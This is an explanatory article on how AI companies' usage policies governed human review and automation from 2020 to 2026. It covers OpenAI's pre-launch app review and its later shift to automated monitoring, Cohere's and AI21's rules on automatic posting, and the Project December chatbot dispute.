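# How AI companies' usage policies changed what AI systems may do on their own, 2020 to 2026

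## What usage policies are and how they regulate autonomy

A usage policy lists the uses of its models that an AI company forbids or allows only under certain conditions. The company publishes the policy, and its customers accept it by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and most other large providers (companies that train a model and sell access to it) have one, under names such as "acceptable use policy" or "usage guidelines". Most entries concern content and conduct, such as fraud, malware, weapons and sexual material involving children. Fewer concern autonomy, meaning how much an AI system may do before a person has to look at it.

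Those few entries have changed a great deal. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI had to approve applications before they could serve real users, and some providers also wanted a person to check the model's text before it reached the public. By late 2026, providers were selling agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions and choose each next step themselves. These agents browse, buy, send messages and write software with little or no step-by-step approval. Tracing these changes takes some care because each provider spreads its rules over several documents, some of which are not binding.

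### The documents and whom they bind

The contract itself is the terms of service, and providers usually write one version for private individuals and another for businesses. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, an index of the company's legal documents, lists terms of use for individuals who use ChatGPT and a services agreement for businesses and developers, who build applications on the company's models. At Anthropic, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans accept consumer terms, while customers of its API, the interface through which a developer's software sends requests to the model, accept commercial terms. The programming agent Claude Code falls under the consumer terms when a hobbyist uses it and under the commercial terms when a company runs it through the API.

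The usage policy is normally a separate document that the terms of service make part of the contract. It can apply to people who have never dealt with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including customers who access them through a cloud company and the end users of other firms' products, so somebody chatting with a shop's assistant may come under Anthropic's rules without knowing it. Product-specific terms add conditions for individual features, such as the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

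Developer documentation and help pages explain how to use a product well, and they bind a customer only if the terms make them part of the contract. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, a study of the consumer terms of six AI services as they stood on 6 November 2025. They counted a linked page only if the terms expressly included it, left out pages that merely offered guidance, and still ended up with 21 documents. A provider can put the advice to keep a person watching an agent in either kind of text, but a customer who ignores it breaches the contract only if that text is part of the contract.

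Model cards and model behaviour policies both resemble usage policies. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that model cards, which accompany a model at release and describe it, often list unsuitable uses but are not enforceable contracts (Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, April 2024). A model behaviour policy sets out what the model will do rather than what the user may do, and it can differ from the usage policy. For example, many providers train their models to be polite, but none of them forbids customers to produce rude text.

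The sanctions mostly concern access. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow down or cap the account's requests, or limit, suspend or terminate the account. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, a customer who breaks the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and can appeal. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a ban can extend to the same user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones. Customers cannot find out beforehand which offence brings which penalty. All six services that Pandit and colleagues examined reserved the right to suspend and to terminate, and none gave criteria for choosing between the two. Four of the six offered some human involvement in that decision.

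All six also made the user solely liable for whatever the model produced. This liability matters more when the product is an agent, and Anthropic now states explicitly that users are responsible for the actions their agents take through tools, browsers and connected systems.

### Who has to look, and when

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect, and *on the loop* when the system acts without prior approval but a person can watch and stop it. Anthropic's current policy includes both arrangements, though it uses only the first term. For certain advice and decisions about individuals, it requires a "qualified human-in-the-loop" to review the model's recommendation before it takes effect. It requires a human on the loop for machinery that could injure someone, where a qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at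 any time.

The phrases alone do not show what a rule requires. That depends mostly on which act the rule covers, who must review the act, when the review happens, and whether the provider requires the review or only recommends it. The review may happen before the application launches, before anyone uses the output, before the system takes an action, or afterwards.

An online shop might use an AI system to write emails to customers. If the system only drafts the emails, and an employee reads each one and presses "send", the employee is in the loop. If the system sends them itself while an employee watches the queue and can halt it, the employee is on the loop. The second arrangement gives the employee less control because sent emails cannot be reliably recalled. If the employee notices a mistake after an email has gone out, halting the queue only protects customers who have not yet been sent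 one.

The reviewer and the timing of the review can vary independently. The provider's own staff might examine the shop's application before launch, judging its design without seeing any emails. If the system can also issue refunds, a confirmation prompt, a pause in which an agent asks its user to approve a particular action, could come before the payment. An employee who had approved the wording of the email would not have approved the refund by doing so. A manager could also review messages after they are sent, by reading a sample every Friday. Whether any of these reviews is compulsory depends on where the provider has written it down.

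Real rules differ considerably on these questions. In 2024, as Klyman records, the Israeli provider AI21 Labs did not allow customers to post its model's text automatically, "without human intervention", on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The rule required human review before public posting, but anyone could do the review. It would not have covered the shop's email to one customer.

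Under Anthropic's current policy, the need for human review depends on the judgement about a person that an AI agent's email conveys, not on the act of sending it. A shop's agent can email a customer about a late parcel without prior review, though the shop is responsible for what the agent does and must disclose that customers are dealing with AI if the agent communicates with them directly. If an insurer's AI system rejects a claim, a qualified person with authority to change the decision must review it before the system emails the customer. This requirement does not apply if an employee rejected the claim and the system only passes on the news or, where the law permits, if the system decides to pay the claim in full.

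### Four kinds of change

When people report that an AI company has loosened its rules, they may be describing quite different events.

A provider can lift a ban, as OpenAI reportedly did in January 2024 when it deleted a line from its usage policy that had prohibited "military and warfare" uses. Other prohibitions in the same policy might still apply to those uses.

A provider can also make human review optional for a use its policy already allows. In October 2022, according to its changelog, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 made a narrower change. It limited the requirements for high-risk uses, including human-in-the-loop oversight, to outputs that reach consumers, so a company using the model in dealings with another business no longer had to have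 a human reviewer.

Providers sometimes start selling a use that no rule mentioned, which requires no change to the policy. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services they examined listed prohibited inputs and outputs, and that none defined a set of permitted ones. A provider whose policy dates from the time of text generators can therefore add a tool that operates a web browser without repealing any rule. Comparing versions of the policy will not reveal the change, and a reader who looks only at the launch may wrongly assume that the company dropped a ban.

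Launching a product in an area that a usage policy already covers does not change the rules, though people can mistake it for a rule change. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, note that in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, while both companies still had special conditions for medical uses. They see a tension between the cautious terms and the marketing. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that either company had removed a review requirement.

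Finally, a provider can tighten a rule. In November 2025 OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". A year later the company had replaced "decisions" with "actions", which it defined to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's interests. The change matters little for a chatbot but a good deal for an agent that files forms or moves money, because such an agent can do harm without making a decision in the usual sense.

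The companies' descriptions of their revisions are a poor guide to what kind of change they made. Anthropic described its 2025 narrowing of the review requirement as a clarification, and OpenAI used the same word in 2026 for its revised requirements on high-stakes uses. A single revision can also loosen some rules and tighten others, so versions have to be compared clause by clause.

### How far the wording is evidence

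The wording of past policies is fairly easy to establish. Anthropic keeps superseded versions online, including the *Usage Policy* that took effect on 6 June 2024, and OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021. However, the changelog does not replace the full texts. Its only entry for January 2024, when OpenAI deleted the line on military use, mentions clearer wording and more service-specific guidance but not the deletion.

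Klyman's Stanford study, the broadest comparison from the earlier years, covers 30 organisations that train models, 12 of which released their flagship models for anyone to download. In the longer version, published in September 2024, Klyman (2024) describes how he went through every policy line by line, listed each distinct prohibited use, and then checked all 30 policies against the full list, counting a match only where the wording was nearly identical. The list came to 127 prohibitions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only 6.

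These numbers measure how detailed a provider's list of prohibitions is, and Klyman warns against treating them as a measure of strictness. All 30 organisations banned illegal content, for example, which covers many things that some policies also list separately. The policies still differed in substance. Among the seven companies whose models Amazon's cloud business distributed, including Amazon itself, Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the categories. On autonomy, the study found that only five of the 30 organisations explicitly restricted automated posting online by the spring of 2024.

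Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as collected in November 2025. They listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, checked the other companies' terms against that list, and added whatever Anthropic lacked. In their summary of 15 broad categories, Anthropic has an entry in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. This method somewhat favors Anthropic and OpenAI, because the categories come from their headings.

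The finding that bears on autonomy is more reliable. Every provider except DeepSeek had specific requirements for high-stakes uses, and most companies gave similar examples, such as credit, jobs, housing, insurance, law and medicine. Even DeepSeek barred professional advice without appropriate professional input. Google's rules were hard to determine because the company splits them between a general prohibited-use policy and separate terms for its APIs. Its condition on professional advice appears in the API terms but not in the prohibited-use policy, so someone who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that Google had no such rule.

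It is much harder to know whether providers apply their rules. Stanford researchers examined ten leading companies in 2023 and found that all ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions, and two gave users any justification when they did so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on revised criteria, five of which concern usage policies. All 13 disclosed who may use their models and for what. The other three criteria cover enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences, and the published scores for these add up to 19 of a possible 39 points. Anthropic earned all three of its possible points, and Meta earned none.

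Providers may be unable to see how people use models that can be downloaded. Even on a service the provider runs, a ban can fail. Davidson and colleagues cite the sexualised images of children that users made with xAI's Grok around the turn of 2026, in breach of xAI's terms. Users, rather than the company's internal checks, appear to have raised the alarm.

A rule can affect what customers do even if it isn't enforced. Klyman expects companies to comply more readily than individuals because their lawyers dislike the risk. Companies are also the customers most likely to build automated systems that act on many people at once. A published rule requiring human review is therefore reasonable evidence of what a cautious business would build, but weaker evidence of what everyone else does.

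Private contracts also limit the evidence, because outsiders seldom see them. Klyman observed in 2024 that a customer might negotiate terms more permissive than the public policy, leaving regulators and the public with a false idea of what was allowed. Anthropic and OpenAI now both say publicly that they make such arrangements. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant partners case-by-case exceptions, which can require written terms and apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions.

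## 2020 and 2021: approval before launch and a person before publication

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, and developers had to request access. The API ran GPT-3, a language model that returned a continuation of whatever text a developer's software sent it. The model could not look anything up, send a message or buy anything unless the developer wrote software that used the returned text to do so. The first rules on autonomy were therefore mostly about text, particularly whether a person had to read it before the public did.

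Selling access also gave OpenAI control over its users that it had lacked with GPT-2, the previous model, which anyone could download. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation, but it could not recall copies they had already downloaded. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave the ability to respond to misuse as one of three reasons for choosing an API, alongside revenue and the high cost of running such large models. It promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion). It also conceded that it could not foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

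### The production review

Developers in the beta could experiment, but they could not release an application to users until OpenAI approved it. In this "production review", OpenAI considered whether it currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who the end users were, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

Open-ended applications had the most difficulty getting approved. OpenAI meant those that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". The search company Algolia, by contrast, used GPT-3 to answer readers' questions from a publisher's own articles. A reviewer can largely predict what such a tool will produce after trying it a few times. If users can type anything into an application, they decide what it is for, so approving it comes close to approving everything the model can write, including fake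 product reviews in large numbers.

A developer could improve an open-ended application's chances of approval by constraining it. OpenAI's list of constraints included a human in the loop, restrictions on who may use the application, processing of the output after the model returns it, content filters, active monitoring, and limits on topics and on the length of input and output. A length limit makes it tedious to produce articles in bulk, and a topic limit keeps a cookery assistant from giving legal advice. A human reviewer who reads attentively can catch a false or offensive sentence on any topic.

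According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), developers had to build in safeguards before launch, such as rate limits, user verification and testing, "or human-in-the-loop requirements". The "or" suggests that an application could pass review without a person checking its output. OpenAI also used the term loosely. Its 2020 announcement mentioned "human-in-the-loop systems to monitor for adverse behavior", which sounds more like a human on the loop, someone who supervises the system without approving each output.

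People could not have checked everything GPT-3 wrote. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using it, and the API was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading all the output would have taken about 37,500 people. A small team could review the applications, however, and OpenAI supplemented that review by monitoring for misuse and attacking some applications itself to find their weak points.

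The review covered more than public products. When a developer posting as Cents asked in OpenAI's forum whether a tool that only formatted documents needed approval, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff said that anyone serving the model's output to more than five people, even colleagues or beta testers, had to request a review. Another developer in the thread described a system in which GPT-3 would pick out the musicians mentioned in a public comment and the server would look up their names in its own database, so users would never see text written by the model. The same person replied that this still counted as going live.

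### What a developer had to submit

OpenAI's form for what it came to call the "Pre-Launch Review" is still online, marked as deprecated. Developers gave their contact details, confirmed that they had read the guidelines, summarized the application in at most five lines and named the API features it used. They also had to make a video demonstration of at most two minutes per feature. It had to show the application handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate, so that the reviewer could see what happened when a user misbehaved.

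Developers next stated on the form how many characters a user could enter and how many tokens, or word fragments, the model could return. Those who wanted more than the default limits had particular reason to include sample prompts, though a few were enough. Developers then described their users and their safeguards. The form's suggested safeguards were rate limits, restricted prompts, filters, humans in the loop, monitoring, and telling users that the content came from an AI. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, "in some cases", a refusal.

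The review was quick, so it probably could not go very deep. The reviewer saw a demonstration chosen by the developer, a description of the safeguards and a handful of prompts. That was enough to spot an application that was dangerous by design, such as a generator of fake reviews, or a chatbot with no filter. It showed much less about what the application would write for its thousandth user, or whether the person the developer had promised would check the output would still be reading carefully by then.

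### The use case guidelines

Reviewers worked from a document called the use case guidelines. The full text of the 2021 versions seems to have disappeared from the web. The surviving sources are OpenAI's changelog, the review form, a developer's handbook from the time, and passages that developers and staff quoted in the company's forum, mostly in undated posts. These sources show how OpenAI organised the guidelines, but not all the details.

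OpenAI divided applications into those it would almost always approve, those it decided case by case, and those it did not allow. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it. The book's sample application answered questions from a file that the developer supplied. Its narrow scope placed it among the "almost-always approvable" uses, but approval was still not guaranteed.

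The changelog that OpenAI still attached to its policy in late 2025 lists the revisions. On 26 February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. On 12 March it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case uses. On 4 August it added information about code generation, but the changelog entry does not show what the new passage required. Codex, a model OpenAI introduced that year, turned plain English into code for a programmer to use, whereas the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 also run the code they write.

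Some case-by-case requirements were very specific. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted the one for summarizers. OpenAI "sometimes" approved these if they accepted no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used the company's filter to block unsafe content. The developer asked whether the limit applied to the user's whole text or to each request, and came away thinking that an application might be allowed to split 600 tokens into four requests, which would have made the limit largely ineffective.

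OpenAI was stricter about chatbots. Passages quoted in the thread *Safety guidance* show that it occasionally approved social chatbots that did not offer companionship, if the developer could reliably confine them to a few topics. General friendship bots faced the same "very high bar", and OpenAI did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual ones. An OpenAI employee told the developer who started the thread, who was building an open-ended chatbot called Raven, that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". When the developer pointed out that, according to the documentation, they were only hard to get approved, the employee said instead that the bar for approval was high.

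OpenAI may also have treated existing partners differently. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Replika, which makes an AI companion, among the companies that tried the API before its 2020 launch.

### A bot that posts to Twitter

OpenAI's competitors Cohere and AI21 Labs also had rules about automatic posting. To see how the three companies differed, suppose a developer wants to build a bot that writes a joke about the news every hour and posts it to a public Twitter account with a few thousand followers.

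If the February 2021 clarification ruled out tools that generate tweets, OpenAI would also have refused a bot that generates and posts them. When a developer asked about a Twitter bot in the forum thread *Query regarding a product*, another member replied that it was probably not allowed. The developer had heard that OpenAI was shutting down older projects of this kind, but had also seen a bot called GPT-3 Naval that had been running for some time, so enforcement was apparently uneven.

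Adding a human reviewer might not have helped. The developer who opened the thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* understood OpenAI's terms to forbid even text that users would copy and paste into social media themselves. Another forum member guessed that a tool that only reworked the user's own draft would be acceptable, because OpenAI's concern was the endless production of misinformation. That would explain why OpenAI did not simply ask for a human in the loop, since a reviewer can catch the model's mistakes but a propagandist would approve misinformation on purpose.

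OpenAI's later retrospective, *Language model safety and misuse*, supports this reading. It explains that the company first built its guidelines around the risks it anticipated. Disinformation for influence operations was prominent among them, but people misused GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes.

OpenAI had looser rules for individuals who occasionally posted text by hand. Its *Sharing & Publication Policy* let them post the model's output on social media if they manually reviewed each text first, attributed it to themselves or their company, and made clear that an AI had generated it. This version of the policy refers to "App Review", a name OpenAI introduced in March 2022, so it is slightly later than the other rules described here. By then OpenAI would consider applications related to social media, but they needed approval before launch.

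The same policy covered books and stories written partly with GPT-3. Authors had to explain the AI's role in a foreword or similar place, and a human had to "take ultimate responsibility" for the published text. OpenAI's sample wording stated that the author had reviewed, edited and revised the draft. A later version, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, drops the sentence about approval for social media applications but keeps the manual review requirement, which took no OpenAI staff time.

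The bot would also have broken the rules of Cohere, a Canadian provider. Under "Unsafe unsupervised uses", an undated version of Cohere's *Usage Guidelines*, from when the company still approved every use case individually, prohibited posting to social platforms "in an automated way". The wording may have been different in 2021. The ban would not apply if a person posted each joke, but the developer would still need Cohere's approval and could not pass off the model's raw text as human writing.

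AI21's *Responsible use*, as it stood in August 2024, would have let the developer serve live users "without any additional approval" if they followed the rules. It banned automatic posting to public audiences of more than 100. In an example close to the developer's case, customers could not run a Twitter bot unless a person checked every tweet before it went out. They could build a bot for a team's seven-person Slack channel, or a customer service bot that talked to any number of people one at a time. As with Cohere, the rule may have been different in 2021.

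AI21 relied on the customer to check each tweet, OpenAI relied mainly on its own staff to keep such applications from launching, and Cohere wanted both kinds of control. AI21's approach required almost no work from the provider and put the check on the finished text, where a mistake would appear. But it depended entirely on the customer's honesty, since AI21 could not easily tell whether anyone had read the tweet. AI21 also required developers to write at least 60 characters of each prompt themselves, unless they used a custom model, which made it harder to offer users a blank prompt box. Applications with more than 100 users a month needed a way to report harmful text.

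AI21's limit of 100 applies to the number of people a single text reaches, so a bot could give bad advice to 10,000 customers in separate conversations without exceeding it. An offensive joke posted once to 150 people would exceed it. The limit makes more sense as a guard against public embarrassment or propaganda than against harm to the individual reader.

The two companies also differed on automated decisions. Cohere did not allow customers to use the model's output in larger systems that would "influence actions, decisions, or policies without a human in the loop". Read literally, this would cover a program that sorts incoming mail. AI21 prohibited automated decisions that could substantially harm people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or religion. A lender that let a model reject applicants without human review would have broken Cohere's rule in every case, but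 AI21's only if the rejections depended on such characteristics. Cohere's clause is the early rule most similar to the rules on high-stakes decisions that most large providers had by 2025.

### Samantha

The best-known dispute over these rules involved a chatbot that posted nothing in public. In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer built Project December, a website where people paid to exchange text messages with characters that ran on GPT-3 or GPT-2. The built-in character, Samantha, was warm and curious, and users could also create their own characters by writing an introductory paragraph and one sample line of speech. In the autumn of 2020 a user named Joshua Barbeau made one that imitated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier.

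The *San Francisco Chronicle* published Barbeau's story in July 2021, and Project December suddenly drew an audience. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the *Chronicle* story, the company raised concerns that people could train racist or overtly sexual chatbots on the site. In an interview on the podcast CodeNewbie, recorded while the site was still running on GPT-3, Rohrer said OpenAI then told him he could keep using its API only if he monitored and recorded all conversations and flagged some of them.

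Rohrer refused because he considered this a gross violation of his users' privacy. On 1 September he announced on Twitter that he had received Samantha's "death sentence" by email. Samantha ran on weaker models for a while, and then Rohrer shut it down himself. Ten days after the email, he claimed in a tweet that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing the accounts it found (quoted in Gadgets 360, 2021). Nearly everything known about the negotiations comes from Rohrer, since OpenAI did not answer a request for comment from *The Register*, the news site that first reported the shutdown.

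Rohrer complained that OpenAI's caution was out of all proportion to the danger. He told *The Register* that users were "consenting adults" and that the company had adopted "a hyper-moral stance". OpenAI had told him that it feared people would follow the chatbot's advice, for example if a depressed user asked whether to commit suicide and it said yes, or if someone asked how to vote. Rohrer called the first case horrible and the second silly. In the CodeNewbie interview he argued that the rules blocked most of the innovative uses of GPT-3, and that Project December had been possible only because it flew "under OpenAI's radar".

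If that is right, it also counts against the review. Project December had served paying customers for months before OpenAI intervened, even though every application with more than five users was then supposed to have the company's approval.

Other developers had similar complaints. In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one said that changes to the guidelines had made an application impermissible halfway through its development. The developer argued that false statements by a game character harm nobody, and that the ban on romantic conversation served only to protect OpenAI from bad publicity. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, listed the risks the rules were meant to reduce. A chatbot might give a wrong answer to someone in a medical emergency or encourage prejudice, violence or self-destructive behaviour. It might also cause physical injury if a developer connected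 it to machinery, the only listed risk in which the system acts on the world directly.

Those risks do not obviously explain why a flirting game character should be worse than a friendly one. An unsigned forum answer, *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational*, adds a better reason, which is that people could become attached to the chatbot. The worry about unreliable output had some basis. Another participant in the thread on the chatbot guidelines had built a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter and asked it whether certain racist words were racist, and it repeatedly answered that they were not.

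The case against Samantha rested on unreliable output and how it could affect the reader. Spam, astroturfing and disinformation were weak arguments, because Samantha's messages went to one person who had paid to receive them. Human review was hard to arrange because the harm would occur as the user read the message, and having a stranger approve each reply beforehand would have slowed the service and destroyed its privacy. OpenAI instead asked for an automated monitoring tool, which would also have intruded on users, though less than a human reader. Rohrer had a point about privacy, but he did not propose another way to protect the suicidal user in OpenAI's example.

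Outside observers were divided. *AI Chatbot Mimics Deceased Fiancée, Raising Ethical and Misinformation Concerns* (2021), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, found no direct harm in Barbeau's use of the site but mentioned warnings about impersonation and large-scale misinformation. The Next Web's *I can’t believe I have to say this* (2021), an opinion piece, defended OpenAI's decision on grounds the company had not given. It objected to experts who encouraged the public to think such programs were nearly sentient, not to people consoling themselves with a chatbot.

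Cutting off a customer also had limited effect when other models were available. Rohrer had already connected Project December to GPT-J, an open-source model by the research group EleutherAI, though the alternatives were weaker than GPT-3. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), a study done with access from OpenAI's academic programme, had called the company's preventive measures strong but warned that copycat models without safeguards could make extremist recruitment easier.

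### The end of the waitlist

Until late 2021, developers needed OpenAI's approval twice, first to access the API and then to launch an application. On 18 November, OpenAI began letting developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting immediately, but it still reviewed applications before launch. The company attributed the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter.

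Three days earlier, OpenAI had renamed its use case guidelines "usage guidelines" and added a section on content. Customers could not knowingly generate, or let others knowingly generate, material in nine categories, including hate, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI included adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and the company intended to allow some of it once the filters improved.

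In the announcement, OpenAI tied the rules to the quality of the automated safeguards. It said it expected to "continue streamlining the process for developers" and to permit more uses over time. Less than a year later, it stopped making developers wait for approval.

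## 2022 to early 2023: from approving applications to monitoring them

At the beginning of 2022, developers still needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to users. By mid-November they could release one without telling OpenAI. OpenAI changed the rule through a series of revisions, most of which take up a single line each in its changelog.

On 19 January the company simplified its guidelines for copywriting and for writing and editing articles. On 9 March it reorganised the rules under the name "App Review" and replaced the old pre-launch form with a simpler one. On 7 June it sorted applications into categories and set requirements for each. This presumably helped developers find the requirements that applied to them, but they still had to wait for an answer.

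A few fragments of the App Review rules survive on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *App review process & terms*, a developer quotes a rule against classifying tweets, with possible exceptions for internal tools that analyse a company's own brand. The developer wanted to warn users before they posted harmful text, and could not tell whether the rule covered that. In *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer planning a storytelling application with fantasy violence believed that all chatbots counted as "high risk". The developer wanted OpenAI's opinion before building anything, and got help by writing to OpenAI's support address.

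### What OpenAI had learned about misuse

OpenAI explained why it was rethinking its rules in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published six days before it introduced App Review. By then it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Some of the misuse, such as spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies, had not featured prominently in its original risk assessments. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

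Both examples are hard to catch before launch. A reviewer can see that a copywriting tool produces advertisements, but not which future customers will use it to advertise a fake cure, and even an honest developer may not know.

OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot with a small number of customers to find out when it could safely allow longer texts. The caps had "little effect on policy violations". OpenAI came to believe that short texts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to amplify misleading content or make it look popular.

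OpenAI did not publish the number of violations or the number of customers in the pilot, and a few customers in a trial may behave better than the general public. Even so, the result weakened the case for a limit that reviewers had applied to many applications. The case against tweet generators remained, and if short posts are the greater danger, OpenAI had more reason to restrict automated posting than it had thought in 2020.

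OpenAI wanted its safety requirements to be as effective as possible while "minimizing excessive friction" for developers. It acknowledged that the interests of developers and the public sometimes conflict, and gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit the people who publish the text but harm "the information ecosystem as a whole". OpenAI had simplified its copywriting guidelines six weeks earlier.

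OpenAI had built classifiers, or automated text filters, for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. But it wrote in the same document that classifying individual outputs reliably was difficult, and that measuring their social impact across the whole API was harder still. Eight months later, the company was relying on monitoring instead of the review.

### What three providers could agree on

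On 2 June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued joint recommendations in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They advised providers to publish usage guidelines that prohibit material harm, for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing, and to name the fields where uses need extra scrutiny. They also advised providers to forbid some high-risk uses altogether, such as classifying people by protected characteristics.

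The three companies also recommended that providers build systems to enforce their guidelines. These "may include" rate limits, content filters, monitoring for unusual activity and "application approval prior to production access". A provider could therefore follow the recommendations by filtering and monitoring, without approving applications.

The recommendations did not include having a person check the model's output before it is published or acted on, although Cohere and AI21 both had such rules at some point and OpenAI's reviewers treated a human in the loop as a useful safeguard. The recommendations discussed people mainly as a source of feedback for training models, and as workers who review outputs for the provider and deserve decent conditions.

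Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the document. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, commended the three companies that published it for taking a first step. But he wanted academia and civil society to help develop the norms, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. OpenAI dropped its approval requirement less than five months later.

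### Launch first, and then no registration

From 25 October 2022, developers could launch an application as soon as they had submitted it for review. OpenAI's registration form required the application to comply with the company's policies and the developer to send end-user IDs, which distinguish one user of an application from another. The IDs let OpenAI trace abuse to a single user instead of blaming the whole application.

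On the form, developers had to provide a description of about two sentences, a screen recording of less than two minutes and a confirmation that the product complied. OpenAI no longer asked them to show how the application handled an irrelevant or inappropriate input. In the changelog, OpenAI also mentioned a move to an "outcomes-based approach" but did not explain the term.

Developers liked the faster process but worried about the risk of launching without prior approval. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one described the change as "a sort of self-assessment" and recalled "long delays for the approval" under the old system. Another worried about spending months on a product and then learning after release that they had misunderstood the rules, and a third suggested some form of approval in principle before launch. One participant hoped that OpenAI's team would now have more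 time for compliance questions but, when asked where to send them, admitted that this was only a wish.

OpenAI's old approval form promised a reply within about two business days, but the developer who started the forum thread *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response* had waited almost two months for permission to serve more users. Another forum member replied that OpenAI had abolished the review the month before.

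On 9 November OpenAI also removed the registration requirement. In a notice quoted in the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said it would instead look for violations using automated and manual methods. It expected this to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

The developer who quoted the notice asked whether users could now use their own API keys in an application, so that OpenAI would bill them directly. Nobody in the thread was sure, though some participants discussed how OpenAI might notice such an arrangement, such as by spotting many keys used from one internet address. Under the old system the developer could have described the plan to a reviewer and received a decision, but now a developer who misread the rules might hear from OpenAI only after the product had customers.

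### How the monitoring worked

OpenAI had released one of the necessary tools that summer, a free service called the Moderation endpoint (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). A developer's software sends it text, and classifiers based on GPT models check whether the text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. The software can then block the text before a user sees it. The company Inworld used the service to keep its virtual characters' lines appropriate.

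These four kinds of content cover only part of what OpenAI prohibited. Fake product reviews and fraudulent emails usually contain none of them, so the company needed other ways to find spam, deception and malware.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) described OpenAI's wider monitoring system. Classifiers and fixed rules flagged content that might violate the company's policies. OpenAI could warn users who repeatedly sent prohibited requests, suspend them temporarily or, in severe cases, ban them. Human reviewers checked whether the classifiers were blocking the right material and studied how people used the models. OpenAI also investigated anomalies in API traffic to find new kinds of abuse.

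In 2021 an OpenAI employee reviewed every application before it reached the public. In 2023 the company still employed reviewers, but they saw a selection of past activity, and much of their work was checking the software that monitored users.

Monitoring shows what people do with an application, not only what its developer chooses to demonstrate. OpenAI could also notice problems that began long after launch, which a single review at the start would have missed. But by the time OpenAI acted, somebody might already have read harmful text or lost money.

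It is also hard to tell from the text whether a person reviews the model's output. Suppose a lender has a model summarise loan applications and recommend decisions. The lender's API requests look much the same whether an employee studies each recommendation or a program rejects applicants automatically. The old review could not verify this either, but it required developers to describe their safeguards, which OpenAI no longer routinely asked about after November 2022.

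### Stated reasons and likely ones

OpenAI explained the decision again in March 2023, when it began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists the removal of the pre-launch review among improvements that followed customer feedback, and describes it as "unlocked" by better automated monitoring. The announcement gives no figures on how much misuse the monitoring caught.

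Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reports that the review was also ended because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved" under the old process. Engadget presented this change as new, though it had happened four months earlier. The article also quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had told TechCrunch that the company was trying to become "super friendly to developers".

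A high approval rate can mean that the review caught very little, or that it worked by deterring developers who expected a refusal. The developer with the fantasy stories did not want to build anything until OpenAI had accepted the concept. Others probably gave up after reading the guidelines and would not appear in the figures.

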